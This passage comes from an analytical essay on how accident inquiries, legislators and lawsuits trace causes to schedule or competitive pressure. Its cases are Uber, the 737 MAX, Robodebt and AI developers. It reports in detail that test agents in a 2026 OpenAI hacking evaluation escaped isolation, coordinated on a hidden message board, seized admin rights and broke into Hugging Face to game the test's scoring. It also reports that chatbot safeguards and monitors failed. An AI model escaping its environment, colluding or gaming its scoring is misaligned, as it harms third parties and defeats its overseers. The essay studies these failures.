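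It is harder to show that a rival caused Uber's hurry. Waymo was preparing to launch a driverless service in Arizona before the end of 2018, according to the Associated Press' *Uber ends self-driving program in Arizona after fatal crash* (2018). According to Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car*, Meyhofer had said that Uber planned to put cars without safety drivers on the road in the same time frame as its competitors, provided the cars proved safe. But he also asked whether Uber could build them quickly and cheaply enough to solve its revenue problems. Uber was making very large losses and, as Fortune (2018) explained, self-driving cars would remove the cost of paying drivers. Because of those losses, Uber would have wanted the cars soon even without competitors.

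The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, offered a different explanation in a concurring statement. He wrote that Uber decided it did not need the second person because "everything was going so well" and the new tablet had made note-taking easier, which he called complacency. If he was right, Uber dropped the precaution because its managers felt confident, whereas the press accounts suggest that they felt behind. Both could be true of different people or different months, since the reported struggle to meet the 20 km target dates from March 2018, about five months after Uber removed the second person.

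*Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email in which Robbie Miller warned senior managers about frequent accidents. According to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018), he sent the warning only days before Herzberg's death. Company records given to the NTSB list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The email is evidence about how Uber handled bad news, but not that competition was responsible.

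The press reports make it likely that a deadline influenced the programme in the months before the crash. The link between the deadline and Uber's decision to use a single operator rests on the timing and on Uber's wish for more test driving. None of these accounts shows that Waymo's schedule prompted that decision.

The NTSB's mandate helps explain why its report on the Uber crash left out competitive pressure. By law, the board determines probable causes and recommends safety improvements without assigning blame, and nobody can use its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages. It sent recommendations to the federal road-safety regulator, Arizona, an association of state vehicle officials and Uber's self-driving unit. Uber could finish building a safety management system and Arizona could vet applications for testing, but none of the four could end the rivalry between Uber and Waymo.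 Still, the mandate did not prevent the board from examining launch deadlines, which a company can move. The board also relied on Uber, a formal party to the investigation, for its account of why the company removed the second operator.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS was conventional automation that followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. The case is useful because accident investigators and legislators both examined it but traced its causes back to different points.

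Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its report on the first crash, Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2019. It listed nine contributing factors. Five concern design and certification:

- wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction
- an incomplete review that led Boeing to judge a single sensor acceptable
- the reliance of MCAS on that single sensor
- the lack of guidance about MCAS in manuals and training
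- a warning of disagreement between the sensors that did not work as intended

Three of the listed factors concern maintenance and record-keeping, including a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The last concerns the crew's difficulty in managing the emergency. The investigators also included decisions made in another country several years before the crash, but they did not list Boeing's schedule or its competition with Airbus.

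The US House of Representatives' transportation committee listed production pressure first among the five main themes of its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020. It found that Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, and that this led to efforts to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) explains that Boeing could design a new aircraft or modify the existing 737, and that modification was faster and cheaper and spared airlines costly simulator training.

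Pilot training provides the clearest link between the market and the crashes. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. The committee obtained minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. Boeing later left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing guidance as a contributing factor, and the committee's documents show a commercial reason for leaving it out.

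The evidence that competitive pressure led Boeing to rely on a single sensor is weaker. The aircraft already had two angle-of-attack sensors, so Boeing could have had MCAS compare them without buying another, and it is not obvious that cost or haste explains why MCAS used only one at a time. The committee also did not establish what Boeing would have done without the A320neo. Even with no serious rival, Boeing might have preferred a cheap update to an expensive new aircraft.

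The two bodies had different jobs. Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and the Indonesian team's recommendations were mostly about design, certification, training and maintenance. The congressional committee oversees the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, and helps to write the laws that govern the agency, so commercial influence over certification was central to its work. However, the committee's majority staff wrote the report, and politicians who want to reform a regulator have reason to emphasise failures that reform could fix, so the internal documents are stronger evidence than the committee's summary of them.

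### Robodebt, a failure without a rival

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that similar organisational failures can occur without competitors. From 2015 to 2019 the government used an automated process to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The process took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

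Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year would give her an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. The scheme could then demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to, unless she produced old payslips showing when she had earned the money. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

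A royal commission into Robodebt, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It could compel testimony and documents, and its terms of reference covered who was responsible for the scheme and how officials had handled concerns about its legality. The commission traced the scheme to a search for budget savings, which were expected to exceed A$1 billion. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the scheme's use of income averaging would require a change in the law, but the cabinet proposal did not mention this. Officials kept the scheme going for years despite further warnings.

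In the case of Robodebt, no other agency was competing to recover welfare debts. A savings target was enough to produce several failures that people often blame on competition, such as automation with too little human checking and managers who ignored unwelcome advice. As with Challenger and Chernobyl, the failures alone do not prove that the organisation was racing a rival.

The Robodebt royal commission could trace the decisions to ministers because the government had asked it to establish who was responsible. It criticised individuals by name and referred some for possible civil or criminal proceedings, which the NTSB has no power to do. But its terms of reference focused on one scheme, so it had less reason to examine how often the search for savings leads governments to run unlawful programmes.

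### From past disasters to AI developers

Two papers published in 2026 use earlier disasters to argue that AI developers face similar dangers. Barkett and colleagues build on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers had noticed damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made it easier to approve the next launch. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which a practice that breaks safety norms comes to seem normal because disaster has not yet followed. This can happen without anyone knowingly accepting the danger, and the engineers and managers she studied sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

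Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms and match each to conditions in AI development:

| Mechanism | Earlier disaster | Claimed counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger: after repeated delays, people urging caution had to prove the launch unsafe | Competition between developers, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle |
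| False assurance from prior success | Challenger: flights that survived damage to the seals | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
| Structural secrecy, in which divisions and hierarchy block information | Three Mile Island nuclear accident: information about workarounds never reached people who could act on it | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
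| Erosion of independent oversight | 737 MAX: Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists six "unlearned lessons". (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) Organisations underestimate risk, as when AI developers treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety. Incentives reward growth and releases, while safety reviewers lack a veto. Constant haste uses up safety margins, and the idea of a "race" encourages this haste in AI. Staff hide bad news. Engineers assume that safe components make a safe system, and so rely on filters added to a model. Organisations push responsibility down to operators and users.

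The operator in the Uber crash has been described as a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure that belonged to a larger system. Prosecutors charged her, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while Uber faced no criminal charges. The NTSB also listed her conduct first in its statement of cause. But the board found that she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, so a fair account has to include both her choice and Uber's decision to have her monitor the automated system alone, a task people are known to do badly.

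The comparisons show that these mechanisms are plausible, but they are weaker evidence of which mechanism mattered in a particular case. Barkett and colleagues use the 737 MAX mainly to illustrate weak oversight, while Kroll and colleagues use it to illustrate incentives. Chernobyl appears under three of the six lessons, as might be expected if disasters have many causes. But with so many categories, an analyst can fit almost any disaster into at least one.

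Some cases also fit the theory of normalisation poorly. Lawyers had warned about averaging before Robodebt began, so the scheme did not drift into illegality through a series of apparent successes. The Boeing minutes suggest that people thought deliberately about how to avoid extra training. The Uber crash, which Barkett and colleagues do not discuss, fits the theory better. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's test fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times.

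### The missing comparison with organisations that did not fail

Both papers take most of their evidence from organisations that failed, and neither reports how many similar organisations were under production pressure but had no disaster. Suppose investigators found production pressure behind all of ten disasters. That finding would be important if only 20 of 100 similar organisations without a disaster were under the same pressure, but we would learn very little about risk from it if 95 were.

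Barkett and colleagues reply that they chose their cases because the records are good, and that organisations that have not failed keep such records private. They accept that the cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". This is a fair defence of the claim that such drift can happen. But in their abstract they go further and argue that AI developers are "predisposed to drift toward failure", which is a claim about how likely failure is.

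They also cite a review of 33 studies, which found signs of normalised deviance in all five industries it covered, from rail to health care. But researchers who study normalised deviance tend to choose places where they expect to find it. If it really is present everywhere, it may be common in organisations that never have a disaster, which would make it a poor way to tell dangerous organisations from safe ones.

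Kroll and colleagues raise a different difficulty, writing that "one tail of error cannot be observed". An accident proves that a system was unsafe, but an unsafe system can also go for a period without one, so some of the 100 organisations in the example may have been lucky. This complicates the comparison, but the comparison is still needed, since luck should even out over enough organisations and years.

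Their paper also describes a success, site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, known as an "error budget", and when a service has used it up, engineers can hold back new features. Executives can usually overrule them, but the practice is designed to make this difficult. Companies that compete intensely have accepted these delays for the sake of reliability. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding outages is in a company's own long-term interest. Where safety conflicts with the company's interests, they think pressure for safety has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

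Barkett and colleagues recommend the NTSB as a model for outside scrutiny of AI because it is independent and publishes its findings in full. Yet its report on the Uber crash contains almost nothing about production pressure, the first of their four mechanisms, beyond the company's remark about running more test vehicles. An AI investigation board that worked the same way could explain the technology and the safety culture very well and still leave out deadline pressure. Its founders would need to instruct it to ask about schedules, targets and competitors.

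Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have little direct evidence from AI companies. They write that resignations by safety researchers and revisions to safety policies are consistent with normalisation of deviance, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they propose coding successive versions of each developer's safety policy and comparing the changes with a timeline of events. Changes should follow new information about safety if developers are learning, whereas rules should loosen after competitive events if deviance is becoming normal.

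Researchers could run the test on public documents without waiting for a disaster. Its weakness is that leading developers release models so often that almost any revision to one developer's rules will follow a rival's release by a few weeks. Researchers would therefore have to show that developers loosen their rules after such releases more often than they tighten them, and more often than they loosen them at other times.

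## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of 2026: official reports and later leaks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published an account in August, and a small team of outside researchers published another on the same day. In September, journalists reported on internal OpenAI emails. Because these accounts concern the same event, comparing them shows how far back each kind of source traces the causes.

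### Warnings from May to July

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access. Instead, many of them exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied them with software. They also found ways onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for information that might help them cheat on the test. They ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

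The main dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used an improvised message board and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Set off an alert by scanning OpenAI's research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
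| 4–6 July | Crashed the software service, which they had controlled as administrators since 26 June | Security staff took the service offline, removed the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | | Learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in, and asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
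| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems, which set off another alert | Stopped the tests and connected the agents to the break-in |

OpenAI's staff had therefore seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also stresses the missed warnings. According to a Reuters story published by CNA, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), researchers found that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for flaws as early as May. OpenAI's technical report had mentioned that agents used other people's accounts on 26 May, but OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence linking this to the July breach.

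Responders to the alert of 27 June recognised the message board that day, but when the service crashed a week later, the leaders handling the incident did not know about it. They blocked the route by which agents had become administrators and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, but the agents soon created another. One group of employees had information that another group needed, which resembles the "structural secrecy" that Barkett and colleagues describe in older disasters.

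### OpenAI's reports

Most of the technical report is about security, the models' behaviour and the company's remedies. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible test questions, models trained to persist and messages from other agents. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating or for breaking into parts of their environment. These causes are all fairly close to the harm.

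The report contains no release dates or staffing figures and does not name any manager who made a decision. It says that the hacking tests resumed on 7 July, one day after the rebuilt service came online, but not who approved the restart or why it happened so soon. It also says that OpenAI had "historically" concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work, but does not explain why.

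OpenAI's planned remedies provide some indirect evidence about its organisation. The company plans to specify which teams must respond to misbehaving models and who may pause a test, and it is building tools to halt tests quickly across the company. These plans suggest that responsibilities had been unclear and that stopping a test had been harder than it should have been. In Reason's terms, both would be latent conditions. But responsibilities can be unclear because a company is in a hurry, has grown quickly or did not foresee the problem.

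OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, is more direct than the technical report. It states that weaknesses in how the company handled early warnings "also contributed to this incident", and that some early signals "should have" led to a faster response, where the technical report says "could have". A researcher who read only the technical report might record the poor handling of warnings as background rather than as a contributing factor.

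Neither document explains what the employees were thinking, which makes the decision of 27 June hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contained essentially no reasoning from the company's staff. OpenAI writes that people did not yet understand the wider implications of the message board. This is plausible, particularly because ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an alert about hacking could have looked like a sign that the test was working. But staff anxious to finish the test on time might have made the same decision. Neither document includes the emails, meeting notes or interviews that could distinguish these explanations.

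### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI also invited in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice when they needed more data.

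Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They estimated from these that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report emphasises agents looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system.

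There was too much material for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand and found errors, and acknowledge that they might not have noticed if the model had misled them. Their detailed account of what the agents did during the attack is therefore less reliable, although the broad outline matches OpenAI's.

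Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions:

- which models were involved
- what instructions the agents had received
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- how they collaborated
- whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed

OpenAI had asked for the last of these. All seven concern the models or the test, and none concerns a manager's decision. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, its planned remedies, the earlier incidents during training and the later attack on OpenAI's systems. The official period began on 26 June, so it did not cover the warning in late May. Almost all the data came from 7 July or later.

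The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they asked about the agents' behaviour and how the company had assembled the data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring about those conclusions, but it does not address the questions the investigators had agreed not to ask.

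After both reports appeared, Fortune (2026) described commentators asking why OpenAI had lacked better monitoring and why it had not stopped the tests after discovering the message board. They also asked why the outside team had so little time and such a narrow scope. The inquiry was independent in that its members reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI had helped set its scope.

### The emails about monitoring

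Stronger evidence about the schedule came from employees, in a New York Times article of 29 September by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, which The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

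Wired also reported in September that OpenAI staff blamed pressure to ship products. After a disaster, people can easily give too much weight to a pressure they already disliked. The emails are better evidence because the employees wrote them before the breach and the journalists saw them for themselves.

The article's opening, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), cites the emails as the source for the employees' concerns and the employees themselves as the source for the lack of new measures. It does not make clear whether the executives' answer comes from the emails or from the employees' recollection. No one has published the whole correspondence, in which the executives might have given other reasons, such as the cost of monitoring or their confidence in the isolated environment.

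According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company was committed to safety, took every concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting concerns. He added that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and had slowed some of its AI development. Current employees and outside security researchers told the Times that the exchange was typical of a company that did not put security first.

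The emails connect monitoring to a release date, which is not in itself evidence of pressure from a rival. The clearest reference to competition in the summary comes from Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security. He thought OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a laboratory that had expanded very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its own systems. This is an outside expert's opinion, and Saxe does not identify a competitor's product that led OpenAI to hurry these tests. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, subtitled his post "They raced ahead, anyway" and blamed greed, which is a different explanation from rivalry. The executives' reported answer does not specifically support either.

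Sabin notes that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. One would expect failures at several companies if the whole industry were hurrying, but also if all of them were testing much more capable models in environments designed for weaker ones, so the pattern does not show which explanation is right.

### From the release date to the missing monitors

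The schedule contributed to the breach only if it led OpenAI to leave out a precaution that could have prevented the harm. The emails are relevant mainly to whether the schedule led OpenAI to leave one out.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch date depended directly on it. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, but the version in the tests had fewer safeguards than the one customers use. A deadline for one model can still affect the testing of another, for example by occupying the engineers who would have set up monitoring for both. Nobody has published evidence that this happened, or that the two employees were writing about ExploitGym in particular.

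OpenAI offers a different reason for the weak safeguards. It turned some of them off to measure what the models could do. If a filter blocks every attempt at hacking, a hacking test will reveal little about a model's ability. This is a good reason for removing such a filter, but it does not apply equally to everything that was missing:

| Safeguard missing from the tests | Would it interfere with measuring ability? | What OpenAI later found |
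|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous hacking requests | Yes, by blocking the task itself | They would have flagged the test as unsafe |
| The instructions and software used in products | Possibly, by changing how the model approaches a task | Attacks on outside infrastructure could become more than 100 times less likely |
| A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen | Possibly, by stopping some of the model's attempts | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs examined |
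| Monitors that read a model's reasoning and alert staff | No, if they only send alerts | They would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

The answers in the middle column follow from how the safeguards work. A monitor that reads a model's recorded reasoning and alerts an engineer does not prevent the model from attempting the task, so the need to measure ability cannot explain why there was no monitor. OpenAI's later policy supports this view, since it now requires such monitoring in all evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

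Trying to measure the models' upper limits may have contributed to the breach in another way. OpenAI let some agents reason for much longer than its products do, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. This longer reasoning was part of what the company wanted to test, whether or not it was in a hurry.

Several explanations for the missing monitors remain possible. The computing power needed to run them costs money, and OpenAI says it is now devoting significantly more computing power to them. OpenAI had also tested the isolated environment and may have considered it secure enough. In that case the cause would be overconfidence, which is how Bruce Landsberg explained Uber's decision to remove its second operator. OpenAI had also covered other work first, and before the breach it was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents and many large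 training runs.

The emails make it more likely that the schedule affected that order of priorities, because employees had pointed out the gap and executives had reportedly responded by citing a date. They do not show that OpenAI would have added the monitors given another month.

### From the missing monitors to the breach

OpenAI states that its present monitors would have detected the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This claim is unusually useful because it answers a but-for question about an AI incident. OpenAI could check it by running the monitors on the saved records of the agents' reasoning, much as Volvo used simulation to check whether its own braking system would have saved Elaine Herzberg.

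However, the claim concerns OpenAI's current system. After the breach, its researchers made the monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had just occurred. A monitor installed in June would have lacked those improvements and might have missed more. OpenAI does not report how its older monitors would have performed.

An alert also prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's security software sent an alert and responders found the message board, but the test continued. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. A warning of more than a day would have left enough time if they had reacted as they did in July, but not if they had reacted as they did in June. So besides better monitoring, OpenAI needed clear rules about when to stop a test and employees willing to use them.

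The safeguards in OpenAI's products might not have prevented the breach. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that customers use made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that joined the attack would leave seven. The real number could be lower, because agents recruited one another and a small group might never have grown. But seven could also be enough, since only one agent had to find working Hugging Face passwords and share them with the others. OpenAI also could not simply have added every product safeguard as a precaution, because the test would then no longer have measured what the company wanted to know.

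There is fairly strong evidence that better monitoring and a firm response would have prevented the breach. The evidence is weaker that the monitoring was missing because of the release date, and weaker still that the release date was chosen because of a competitor. Someone who thought each of these three claims 70% likely, given the ones before it, should think all three together only about 34% likely (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). That would be enough to list competition as a possible contributing factor, but not to name it as a cause.

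A coder using only the August reports could record faulty isolation, badly designed test questions and poor handling of warnings, but would have no grounds for recording a deadline until some evidence of one emerged a month later.

### Who could investigate the decisions

METR had already described what an independent investigation should examine after AI agents misbehave. Wijk and colleagues explain that six of their seven questions had close counterparts in that earlier proposal. They did not cover three of its other topics, which were:

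- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how developers could correct it

An inquiry that covered all of these topics would have been considerably better than the one OpenAI agreed to. It could have examined the events of May, for example, and perhaps found out why training had rewarded agents for breaking out of their environment. But the topics all concern the agents' tendencies. The question about training comes closest to management, because people choose what to train a model on and when to stop. Even so, investigators could answer it completely without asking whether anyone was working to a deadline.

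To examine management decisions, investigators would have to find out who decided that the monitors would not cover these tests and what alternatives that person considered. They would also need to know who approved the restart on 7 July, which releases depended on the results and whether anyone proposed a delay. They could not learn this from transcripts of the agents' reasoning and would need planning documents, emails and interviews with executives. OpenAI's right to remove non-public information would also matter much more, because companies usually treat release dates as commercial secrets.

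Employees can supply such information informally, but they may be punished for it. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the start of October. Two of them had worked on its investigation of the breach, including Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the breach. Korbak said the company had told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. The public evidence does not show who is right. In a joint letter, the three wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, and warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

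Public authorities can demand evidence without an invitation from the company or employees willing to come forward. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach, and Sabin reports that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its internal documents. Those documents could show whether the executives' answer about the release date was a passing remark or the reason the tests went ahead without better monitoring.

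## Lawsuits and insider testimony about rushed chatbot releases

People who sue a company can force it to hand over internal documents and make its managers answer questions under oath. But they have to set out their accusations first, often based on little more than press reports. Most of the lawsuits over GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in May 2024, are still at that stage. In one, the plaintiffs claim that a race with Google led, through a series of steps, to a teenager's death.

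### The week of testing in May 2024

In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests so that GPT-4o could launch on the date the company's leaders had chosen. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the tests took one week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said.

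OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. According to Futurism, a member of the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, said that dry runs had left enough time to complete the tests, but admitted that the testing had been "squeezed" and that the team had resolved not to repeat the experience.

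Both sides therefore agree that testing was hurried, but not that the haste made it worse. A week may be enough for a team that has rehearsed, and neither summary gives the time OpenAI originally planned for testing. OpenAI also held back GPT-4o's voice feature until the autumn for more safety tests, so the launch date did not override every check. The Decoder adds that managers may have thought the dangers of current AI were exaggerated. Managers who believed that might have kept the tests short even without competition from a rival.

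The hurried tests were for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They were not designed to show how ChatGPT would respond to a suicidal user, the subject of many of the later lawsuits.

### The update that flattered users

A year later, OpenAI explained in unusual detail how a smaller release had gone wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

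OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that steers a model towards some answers and away from others. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

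The checks before release gave mixed results:

- **Offline evaluations**, which run the model on prepared questions, generally looked good.
- **An A/B test**, which gave the new version to a small number of users, suggested that they liked it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- **A specific test for sycophancy** did not exist, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

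OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Users' approval had helped shape the model in training and then helped persuade managers to release it, and a flattering model would tend to win approval at both stages.

The post-mortem does not mention a rival or a deadline. The omission proves little, because OpenAI chose what to include, but the mistake could have happened without haste. Another month of the same tests would probably have missed the flattery, because none of them measured it. More time might have helped if managers had used it to find out what was bothering the expert testers. Relying on users' approval seems to reflect a commercial incentive more than competitive pressure.

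### How the Raine complaint links a launch date to a death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The flattery update came two weeks after his death, so it cannot have contributed. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. In October they amended their claim to allege that OpenAI had weakened its self-harm safeguards before his death, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025).

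Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers, describes a chain of events that can be split into six steps:

| What the Raines allege | Public support for it |
|---|---|
| Altman learned that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May 2024, and moved GPT-4o's launch from later that year to 13 May | Allegation |
| The new date reduced months of planned safety testing to one week | Unnamed insiders described the week to the Washington Post; a preparedness team member called the testing "squeezed" |
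| Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm | Allegation |
| The rush produced contradictory rules for how ChatGPT should behave | OpenAI published the rules; that haste explains them is an allegation |
| ChatGPT's safeguards became less reliable in long conversations | OpenAI acknowledged this in August 2025 |
| These failures contributed to Adam's death | The complaint quotes his conversations; that the failures contributed is an allegation |

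OpenAI chose to publish the documents behind the fourth and fifth steps. The complaint does not quote any internal email or schedule that explains the launch date, and the insiders who described the week of testing spoke to a newspaper, not under oath. The Raines make all their claims about OpenAI's conduct "upon information and belief", which means they believe the claims are true but lack first-hand knowledge. No court has made a finding on any of the six steps.

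OpenAI's launch one day before Google's suggests competitive pressure, but a company can time an announcement to upstage a competitor without reducing its testing. The argument that competition shortened testing therefore depends largely on the claim that OpenAI had planned to launch later in the year. The Raines also allege that unnamed investors pressed for an early release to meet "financial and/or competitive objectives", so it is unclear whether the investors were worried about rivals or returns.

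In its account of the GPT-4o launch, the complaint quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. But The Decoder says he left in February 2024, three months before the launch. His remarks may show that OpenAI had rushed earlier work, but they are weaker evidence about the week in May because he was no longer there.

### Would more time have exposed the fault?

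The complaint's best evidence that OpenAI missed a test comes from the company's report on GPT-5, a later model. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when tested with one question at a time but only 73.5% in more realistic conversations with several turns. The Raines infer from the report that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o by asking one harmful question at a time.

A test with longer conversations in May 2024 might therefore have revealed the problem, as the dropped test would have in the invented chatbot case. However, OpenAI published the lower score in August 2025, 15 months after the launch. If time had been the only obstacle, the company could have run the test in the summer of 2024 and repaired the model before Adam began using it regularly that September. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI thought long conversations were important enough to test. In that case, a later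 launch would have helped only if someone had used the extra weeks to try a new kind of test.

OpenAI said in its May 2025 post-mortem that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launch, so Adam was probably talking to a different version from the one staff had hurried to test. Each update gave OpenAI another chance to find the fault, which makes the original launch date a more distant cause.

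The Raines offer a second explanation, that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules to keep people talking. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. The Raines interpret this as a ban on any discussion of suicide. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with its Model Spec, under which ChatGPT should give users in distress space to feel heard and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section asking for extra care. According to the complaint, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

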